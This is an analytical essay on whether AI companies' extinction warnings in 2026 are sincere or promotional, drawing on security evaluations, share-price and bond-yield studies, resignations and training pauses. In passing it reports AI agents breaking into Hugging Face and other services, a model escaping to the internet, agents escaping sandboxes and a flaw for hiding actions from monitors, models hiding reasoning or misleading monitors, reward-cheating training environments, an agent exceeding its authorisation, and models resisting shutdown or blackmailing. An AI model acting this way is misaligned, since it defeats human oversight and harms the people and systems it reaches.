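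The restriction was temporary, like OpenAI's. By November Anthropic was selling two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has filters that block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser filters.

The episode brought Anthropic commercial opportunities as well as attention. Its partners include some of the world's largest software buyers, and their free use was due to run out. By May it had also launched Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws, and large customers can now use Mythos 5.2 through it. Altman's joke about the shelter fairly described that business. But companies buy security products because they fear hackers, and nothing in this case suggests that Anthropic's customers were paying because they feared extinction.

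### What a confirmed claim can prove

AISI's results are strong evidence that Anthropic did not invent the capability. Suppose, for illustration, that a company that told the truth about its model would pass such a test 80% of the time, and one that made the capability up would pass 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 16, so someone who began with even odds should end up 94% confident that the capability is real.

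The same result is almost useless as evidence of whether Anthropic wanted publicity. A company with a dangerous model would pass the check equally often whether or not it wanted attention, so the likelihood ratio is 1. True claims can be excellent marketing, and they are safer than false ones when a government institute is checking.

For extinction, the ratio is slightly above 1. Hacking would help an AI system that escaped human control, so a world with capable AI hackers is a little closer to the scenarios that Hubinger fears. But the system would also need a goal that led it to escape and a way to kill people who were fighting back, and AISI tested for neither.

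Both companies described their models more accurately than they predicted the consequences. GPT-2 wrote credible text and Mythos Preview broke into networks, but the predicted wave of misuse had not arrived nine months after the GPT-2 announcement or seven months after the Mythos Preview one. Extinction warnings are also predictions about consequences, in this case those of a system that nobody has built yet. Anthropic's good record of describing existing models is a reason to think its people are honest about what they see, but a much weaker reason to accept their forecasts.

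### Two famous cases are not a sample

People remember GPT-2 and Mythos because in each case a company withheld a model and critics accused it of showing off. If OpenAI had released GPT-2 without comment, nobody would now be checking whether it was dangerous. The two cases also aren't independent, since Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Withholding models and warning about them may partly be a habit of a few people rather than of the whole industry.

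A fairer test would start from system cards, the documents in which companies describe the tests they ran on a new model. A researcher would list every statement about danger, including reassuring ones, and decide before checking them what would make each one correct. If the warnings were promotional, most of the errors should overstate the danger.

At least one recent dispute is over whether a company understated a danger rather than exaggerated it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it decided that the model did not cross one of its thresholds for autonomous AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about AI more than most people do, objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had just estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in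 ability. If he is right, Anthropic understated a danger that bears more directly on extinction than hacking does, since Jacob Coxon's fear is self-improving AI.

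## What share prices and investors show

If extinction warnings work as promotion, investors should value AI companies more highly after hearing them. The first large test came when stock markets opened on Monday 14 September 2026, after Dario Amodei had called over the weekend for the AI industry to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which he published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

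- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its work. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

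Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sam Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, also from Outlook India, reports that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

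### The fall of 14 September

Chip shares fell sharply. Reports from that day give different figures because some cover early trading and others the close. The early figures below for Nvidia, AMD, the chip index and SoftBank come from The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Most of the closing figures come from the Korean site iNews24.

| | During the day | Close |
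|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.5% (early) | −3.36% |
| AMD | −5.6% (early) | −4.40% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −6% (early) | −5.86% |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −13.2% (lowest point) | −11% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.8% (early) | −0.56% |
| S&P 500 | −0.8% (early) | −0.48% |

Nvidia alone lost $176.6 billion of market value. 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* ("Calls to slow AI hit chip shares", 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 8.32% over the five trading days ending with Monday's close. But about 5 percentage points of that fall came in the previous week, before anyone could trade on the essay.

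### How much of the fall was abnormal

Nvidia's shares usually fall when the whole market falls, so part of Monday's drop may have had nothing to do with Amodei. The abnormal return leaves that part out:

abnormal return = actual change − (beta × change in the market)

Beta measures how far a share typically moves when the market moves by 1%. In early trading, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, was down 1.7%. With an illustrative beta of 1.5, Nvidia would be expected to fall by 1.5 × 1.7%, or 2.55%. It fell by 3.5%, so its abnormal return was −0.95%. By this calculation, the market's decline accounts for almost three-quarters of Nvidia's early fall.

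The calculation understates the essay's effect, because the Nasdaq 100 includes Nvidia and many other companies whose value depends on AI. If the essay also pulled down the index, subtracting the index's fall removes part of the essay's effect. Suppose the index would have fallen only 0.5% without the essay. Nvidia's expected fall would then have been 0.75%, and its abnormal return −2.75%.

The choice of index and time of day changes the answer considerably. The table again uses an illustrative beta for Nvidia, and AMD's beta comes from IBTimes Australia's *AMD Stock Sinks 5.94% to $485.46*.

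| | Beta | Expected change | Actual change | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, early, against the Nasdaq 100 | 1.5 | −2.55% | −3.5% | −0.95% |
| Nvidia, early, against the S&P 500 | 1.5 | −1.2% | −3.5% | −2.3% |
| Nvidia, close, against the Nasdaq Composite | 1.5 | −0.84% | −3.36% | −2.52% |
| AMD, close, against the S&P 500 | 1.79 | −0.86% | −4.40% | −3.54% |

Even the S&P 500 is a poor benchmark. Kathleen Brooks of the broker XTB told Dow Jones that more than half of the index's sectors have links to AI (*KI-Sorgen drücken Chip-Aktien ins Minus*, "AI worries push chip shares into the red"). A single day also proves little about a volatile share. If Nvidia's abnormal return is often two percentage points up or down on an ordinary day, −0.95% is unremarkable and −2.5% is only slightly unusual.

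### Other news and the shares that rose

Investors had other bad news that Monday. Brent crude rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% for the first time since October 2023, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at about 92%. Altman had also said over the weekend that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. This makes SoftBank's fall especially hard to interpret, because a later listing delays when SoftBank can sell its OpenAI shares to the public.

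Oil and interest rates do not easily explain which shares went up. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that by late morning Alphabet had gained almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%. These companies buy enormous numbers of chips. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told her that if AI progress slowed, they could stop building data centres and profit from those they already had. Shares in some cybersecurity and software companies rose by as much as 15%. Dow Jones explained that investors had been selling these shares all year because they feared new AI models would replace the companies' products.

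Shares in chip sellers fell, while shares in some chip buyers and companies threatened by AI rose. This is consistent with investors thinking slower development had become a little more likely, and it matches the earlier prediction that a chip supplier has the most to lose from a warning.

Share prices cannot show whether the warning helped the companies that gave it, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded. Of two listed companies whose leaders supported Amodei, SpaceX, which includes Musk's AI business, was down 2.5% in early trading, while Microsoft rose. Max Kettner of HSBC thought a slower build-out might eventually make AI companies more profitable, according to Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026). Brian Judge makes the same argument about the laboratories, but share-price gains at Alphabet and Meta support it only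 indirectly, since both earn most of their money from advertising.

### Danger and delay

Amodei's essay warned of danger and proposed a slowdown, and the two should affect share prices differently. Investors can take a warning as a sign that a product is powerful, while a slowdown means fewer chips, later models and perhaps slower sales growth.

The week before, investors had heard a warning without a plan when Jacob Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%. Peck asked several market professionals about it for an article published on 10 September. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, told her that investors did not care about an AI apocalypse and that the question did not usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the fear might even help AI companies, because if AI is that dangerous, businesses and governments have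 to buy more of it to defend themselves. He said the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the tour on which a company pitches to investors before selling shares.

Singh's comments are the most direct support from the financial world for the idea that warnings of doom raise company valuations. But he was describing how investors might reason, not reporting a trade, and his argument applies much better to hacking than to extinction, because customers can't buy protection from extinction. Others Peck interviewed disagreed with him. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that such warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried much more about an operational failure like the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's value.

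Nvidia's shares also fell in the week of Coxon's resignation, so the prices don't quite show that investors ignored the danger and reacted only to the proposed delay. IBTimes Australia attributes that week's fall in chip shares to high valuations and rising bond yields, but too much was happening to tell how much of the fall each cause explains.

Many investors also doubted a slowdown would happen. Luria noted that no laboratory had announced a halt to training. Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals pushed ahead, and President Trump had dismissed the critics of AI the day before. Share prices would therefore probably fall further than they did on Monday if investors believed a slowdown was coming. If a binding slowdown would destroy 40% of Nvidia's value, as in the earlier valuation model, an abnormal return of −2.5% implies that investors raised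 its probability by only about six percentage points.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* and The Straits Times report that Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" to sell shares and gave safety as the reason. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, called the industry leaders' warnings "hype and puffery" and "cover for real uncontrollable slowing growth". This is an unusual version of the argument that the warnings are promotional, because it holds that companies talk about danger to hide disappointing sales rather than to look powerful.

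Later news made Burry's suspicion more plausible for OpenAI. In December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely higher than two months earlier and almost 20% below its target for the quarter, according to *Anthropic Aktie* ("Anthropic shares", 2026). A company that expected such numbers would have a commercial reason to delay its listing. But the Journal blamed the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI had not released when Altman spoke, so he may not have expected them. Burry's theory doesn't fit Anthropic well, because its sales were growing fast when Amodei wrote the essay.

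The postponement is weak evidence about Altman's motives. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027, a delay of several months, and Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

### Existential risk in a prospectus

Anthropic went ahead with its share sale. Its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, lists risks on 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX's lists them on 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that models might resist being shut down or try blackmail to stay in use, and that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

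These statements provide almost no evidence of what the directors believe, even though they appear in a legal document. American law requires companies to disclose material risks, and lawyers add remote ones to guard against lawsuits. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

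Anthropic devoted 28% of the pages in its prospectus to risk, while SpaceX devoted at most 15%. SpaceX also develops AI and its lawyers worked under the same law, so general legal caution can't explain the difference. The difference could reflect sincere concern, Anthropic's unusual business with heavy commitments to buy computing power, or its lawyers' knowledge that its executives had already publicly warned of catastrophe. A company would look dishonest if its prospectus omitted a serious danger that its chief executive had predicted.

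Anthropic did use safety to attract investors, but outside the document's risk section. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. In an article carried by Boston 25 News, Associated Press reporters wrote that AI's enormous risk and potential were together, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. The risk section has a different tone, repeatedly describing terrible events and then adding that they "could adversely affect our business".

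Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI accident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. That would be an odd way to promote the company to investors, because shareholders might have to bear the uninsured loss.

### The November share sale

Anthropic's bankers first expected to sell the shares for $70 to $78 each, then raised the price to $83. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* reports that the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to Mediafax's *Acțiunile Anthropic, dezvoltatorul Claude, au scăzut cu 12% după debutul spectaculos* ("Anthropic shares fell 12% after a spectacular debut"). The sale raised about $81 billion, the most in history, on a day when the main American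 indexes reached seven-month lows.

This does not show that extinction warnings raised Anthropic's share price, although a critic could see it as proof that they did. We would need to know what investors would have paid for the same company without the warnings, and no such company exists. Anthropic also had other attractions, the most obvious being its revenue. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that revenue reached $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025.

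Investors also had few alternatives. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX said some of the demand might come from people who did not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Index funds could take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, and they must buy whatever is in the index they follow, regardless of their managers' views on extinction.

The first-day jump is even less informative than the offer price, because it measures how far the bankers' price fell below what the market would pay. By the close, investors who bought at $83 had gained $14.17 a share, or almost $14 billion on 980 million shares. Anthropic could have raised much of that money by charging more. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) was not surprised by the jump or the volatility, because opinions about the company's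 future profits differed wildly.

Ten weeks after Hubinger's post, Anthropic completed a record sale at a price above its original range. The warnings may have lowered the price somewhat, but the sale at least shows that they did not stop investors from buying.

### Safety news since the listing

Once Anthropic had a share price, people could watch how it responded to news about safety. The early results point in both directions.

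| Date | Safety news | Anthropic's shares | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Employees fear that unreleased models are too dangerous to release | −6.6% | AI shares fall widely; the Nasdaq Composite loses 1.4%; Amodei discloses a share sale |
| 30 November | Anthropic has delayed training its next model for safety reasons | +15.9% | The Nasdaq Composite gains 1.45%; index funds have to buy; an analyst expects annualised revenue to keep growing |
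| 3 December | American agencies and technology companies discuss AI's threat to encryption | +8.3% | Analysts recommend the shares |

Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* before the market opened on 24 November, drawing on more than two dozen sources. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises the insiders' claims, including that some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Within hours, Democratic politicians called for oversight of the laboratories. Anthropic's shares closed below $83 for the first time that day.

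Assuming a beta of 1.5, the shares should have fallen by 2.1%, which leaves an abnormal return of −4.5%. But three previous days of trading are too few to estimate a beta reliably. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) attributes the fall to the sell-off in technology shares, high valuations and a filing from the evening before showing that Amodei had sold shares worth more than $280 million. It does not mention safety. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026) also blames a general fall in AI shares.

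Six days later, Anthropic's shares rose 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Amodei had recently announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January to improve safety and security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published around the same time, he proposed legislation with "speed limits" to prevent fully automated self-improvement.

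The rise in Anthropic's shares does not clearly show that investors reward caution, or the impression of it. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated market note, classes the delay as bad news for the shares and attributes the rise to other things, including an analyst's estimate that annualised revenue could reach $89.1 billion by December. It also cites MSCI's decision to include Anthropic in its global indexes from that day's close, which required many funds to buy the shares. The rise was so large, and coincided so closely with these purchases, that it could have masked any effect of the safety news.

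The December rise fits the promotional explanation better. The US National Security Agency had warned about AI and encryption, and finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026) says the warning gave extra weight to Anthropic's own cryptography research, which had helped the shares. Here, evidence of a danger also seems to have shown investors what Anthropic can do. But the official message was partly reassuring, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use. The danger was also, again, one that customers can pay to protect themselves from.

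The shares have been too volatile for any of these days to provide much evidence. They fell to $73.85 on 25 November and rose about 65% in eight days to a record of more than $122 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. A useful study would need dozens of dated warnings, a reliable estimate of how much the shares move with the market (their beta), and a rule for excluding days with other important news.

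### Extinction and interest rates

Even a good study of abnormal returns would reveal little about how likely investors think extinction is. An abnormal return compares a share with the rest of the market, so it cancels out much of the effect of a danger that threatens everyone equally. Suppose a share and a bond will both pay out in ten years, and the chance that nobody will be alive to collect rises from zero to 10%. Both lose 10% of their value, so their relative value doesn't change. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) derive a general version of this result in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

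Economists therefore look at interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish reason, as Andrews and Farboodi summarise their work, that people who doubt they will be alive in the future have less reason to save. Borrowers must then offer higher rates to attract money. People who expect AI to make them rich also save less, since they will have plenty later. In a simple form:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (risk aversion × expected growth) + yearly chance of extinction − an allowance for uncertainty

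The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Risk aversion, in this formula, measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer, and economists often set it at about 2. Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year if spread evenly. If all investors came to believe it, real interest rates should rise by about one percentage point. With risk aversion at 2, an extra half a percentage point of expected growth would have the same effect, so a high rate could reflect either hope or fear among investors. Chow and his colleagues compared countries and found that medium-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

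Sceptics have used the same theory. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that interest rates would already be high if investors expected AI to transform the world, for better or worse. The ten-year yield of 5% in September 2026 does not refute this, because it includes expected inflation, and traders attributed its rise largely to inflation worries. Dow Jones reported that the yield had fallen slightly by midday on 14 September, when Amodei's warning was widely covered in newspapers.

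### Bond yields when new models appear

Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields on US government bonds changed in the weeks around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose bonds because a government's payments do not depend directly on AI companies' profits.

Bond yields fell after AI releases. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days before and after each release, the p-value was 0.039 after correcting for testing many bonds at once, which means that dates with no connection to AI would produce so extreme a result about 4% of the time. With a window of 30 days either side, the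 p-value was 0.132, which is not strong evidence. More than half of the releases were in 2025, so the longer windows overlap a great deal.

They also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, which suggests that bond investors were responding to news about AI progress.

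Yields fell on average when better AI models were released, whereas fear of extinction should push them up. In the simplest version of the economic model, the average release lowered either the yearly probability investors assign to an extreme outcome, by 0.098 percentage points, or the growth they expect, by 0.049 points. An extreme outcome can be extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. Read literally, the result means that investors became less worried about extinction, less hopeful about abundance, or more pessimistic about growth.

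Andrews and Farboodi say that their data cannot decide between these readings and two other explanations for lower yields. Good news about AI may mainly enrich people who save most of what they earn and put part of their gains into safe bonds, or it may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Either would lower yields without any change in the fear of extinction. They also mention work by Björkegren, who found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest that investors take large economic effects from AI seriously, but they tested releases rather than warnings. A researcher could use the same method to study warnings, given enough that did not coincide with a launch.

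### Whether investors demand payment for AI risk

A risk is "priced" if investors demand a higher return for holding the shares most exposed to it. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests this using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mention both AI and some kind of risk. A program sorted the articles into 18 recurring themes, and Shen matched 14 of them to the seven categories in an AI risk database maintained at MIT. She then measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in the news about each category, and whether the more sensitive shares later earned higher returns.

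Only exposure to news in the misinformation category was reliably linked to share returns. The shares most sensitive to this news earned between 0.49% and 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustments for other well-known influences on returns. Despite the category's name, most of the articles Shen read behind its largest peaks were about regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary promises by technology companies. She concludes that investors may want compensation for uncertainty about AI policy. This fits the reaction to Amodei's essay, when investors seemed to respond more to the prospect of slower development than to the danger he described.

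Shen could not test the category closest to extinction, which covers AI safety, failures and limitations, because it produced no usable series of daily news. Her results therefore don't show that investors ignore extinction risk. She had not expected investors to price the risks in this category, because most technical failures so far have affected particular systems and their users. The news articles she analysed end in December 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings that followed. Even with newer articles, her method would be hard to apply to extinction risk, because it depends on some companies being more exposed to a risk than others.

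## What companies and employees did when warnings had a cost

The speakers' beliefs are easier to judge from what they were willing to lose than from share prices, which show what investors made of the warnings. For each act, such as an employee forfeiting shares or a company delaying a product, it helps to ask what the person or company gave up, whether they could recover it later, and whether the act also brought them something they wanted.

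### Resignations and forfeited shares

Geoffrey Hinton gave up little money when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75, had worked there since Google bought his small company for $44 million in 2013, and said he was getting too old for technical work. Nobody has reported that he forfeited any shares. He said he resigned so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had behaved responsibly. His resignation is weak evidence of sincerity because he sacrificed little, but it removed one reason to doubt him, since he no longer worked for a company that sold AI.

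Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He had worked on governance there and had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI required departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he said was about 85% of his family's wealth.

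In the end Kokotajlo lost nothing. After Vox published the terms that May, Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. But Kokotajlo had decided before the story came out, when he could expect to lose his. He could have resigned, signed the papers and kept quiet, so he was prepared to give up the shares for the freedom to criticise. He has since become well known as a forecaster of AI, but if he was insincere, he would have had to foresee that this career would be worth more to him than $1.7 million.

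Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, Axios reports. Neither he nor Axios put a value on what he gave up. The shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic's record share sale, so they were probably worth a lot and close to becoming easy to sell. Axios contrasts him with researchers at other companies, especially Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably collected their shares.

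Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. That is true, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. A warning that damaged only Anthropic might help OpenAI, but one that led to a binding slowdown would probably cost him money. He accused both companies and asked for an industry-wide slowdown, so his OpenAI shares are weak evidence that he spoke for profit.

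He is also a useful witness about Anthropic, because he had just accused it of gambling with people's lives and had little reason to flatter it. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Anthropic researcher leaves over fears of 'uncontrollable' AI"), citing The Wall Street Journal, says that he moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He left because he concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. But he also told Axios that the company sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, sincere people at Anthropic believed what suited their employer.

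### Those who signed and those who stayed

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at publication and 1,324 later, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development.

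Employees who signed the 2026 letter risked little, because they were publicly agreeing with their bosses. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that some of the most senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The letter asked for tools that might one day make a slowdown possible, but it didn't ask anyone to stop work. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies took a bigger risk in September 2024, when they asked California's governor to sign a safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The 2026 letter is therefore better evidence of how widely staff hold the concern than of how strongly they hold it.

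Most people who share the concern stay in their paid jobs. Evan Hubinger, for example, works on alignment, so his choice is easier to understand: someone who fears misaligned AI has good reason to do that work. Engineers who share his estimate but work on making models more capable usually justify it by arguing that somebody worse would otherwise win the race.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep the promise, personal enrichment explains less of their behaviour, though the remaining fifth would still be an enormous fortune.

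| | Gave up | Could it be undone? | What it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | A salary late in his career | Probably | Freedom to speak and a huge audience |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Risked vested shares worth about $1.7 million | Yes, OpenAI let him keep them | Freedom to criticise, and later a reputation |
| Coxon, 2026 | All his unvested Anthropic shares | No | More than 100 million views |
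| Signatories, 2026 | Nothing obvious | Not applicable | Agreement with their employers |
| Staff who warn and stay | Nothing obvious | Not applicable | Pay, shares and some influence over safety |

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It also required new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure for the cost.

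Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, and that the agents had hacked four services besides Hugging Face. Any company whose software had just broken into five outside services would have had to repair its security, regardless of its executives' views on extinction risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI was under increased scrutiny and had begun to rewrite its main safety document.

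A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by finding unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed these problems before resuming training on 1 October.

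Outsiders can check only part of this. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

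OpenAI also gave up two models. It decided never to resume training the one that had reached the internet. Abandoning a partly trained model is expensive and hard to explain as publicity. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation". That decision has a commercial explanation as well, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by December, so shelving GPT-6.1 cost it only some weeks of sales.

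Anthropic's most informative pause began in April, before the summer's accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and others had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. During the same period, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

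Anthropic published this account on 31 August, four months later, so it can't have ordered the freeze for immediate praise. The work also had ordinary benefits, since environments that reward cheating produce worse models and good models are targets for theft. But a company indifferent to losing control of AI would have had less reason to worry about hidden reasoning. If the account is accurate, the freeze is modest evidence of sincerity, though most of the account comes from Anthropic alone.

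After its own models gained access to outside computers, Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and suspended hacking tests of unreleased models. Most of that work had resumed by the end of August. Its later two-month delay to the next model's pretraining could set the company back further. If the length of task AI can complete doubled every four months, for example, a rival that kept working through a two-week pause would end up with AI that could complete tasks about 8% longer than Anthropic's. After a two-month delay, the difference would be 41%.

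| Pause | Given up | Resumed? | Other reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | About a month of changes to training; most new product features | Yes | Better models; protection against theft |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of some training; longer for the largest run | Yes | Repairing security after a break-in |
| Anthropic, August | Several weeks of its riskier training | Mostly | Repairing security after its own incidents |
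| OpenAI, September | 11 days of training its most capable models; one model for good | Yes, except that model | Repairing security again |
| OpenAI, October | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Replaced by a later model | Customers want obedient agents |
| Anthropic, November | Two months before the next pretraining run | Planned for January | Reassuring the public and officials |

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

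In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

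Anthropic's withdrawal of the promise is the best evidence against the company in this comparison. The promise didn't constrain Anthropic in 2023, when no model came near the danger it described. Anthropic withdrew it as models became more capable and the promise became more likely to constrain the company, which is what we would expect if the warnings were promotional. Anthropic argues that stopping alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. A sincere person could believe that in 2026, but could also have believed it in 2023, since competition was the reason people wanted such promises.

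Anthropic's later conduct complicates the charge, because the company paused more work in the nine months after dropping the pledge than it is known to have paused while the pledge was in force. Hindustan Times quotes Dario Amodei as promising, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He did not repeat February's exception for competitors. If a rival catches up, Anthropic will have to break the new promise or go against the spirit of the old exception.

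### New models and safety research

AI companies have kept releasing new models despite calls to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days later. OpenAI released a model on the same day as Opus 5.5. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier.

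The releases don't strictly contradict the essay, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, and Anthropic had probably finished training both models before he published it. But the releases show that Anthropic had given up little by then as a result of his call. The same is true of the company's June paper, which asked for a way to slow or pause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the paper also admitted deep uncertainty about whether anyone could solve alignment if AI began to improve itself without human help.

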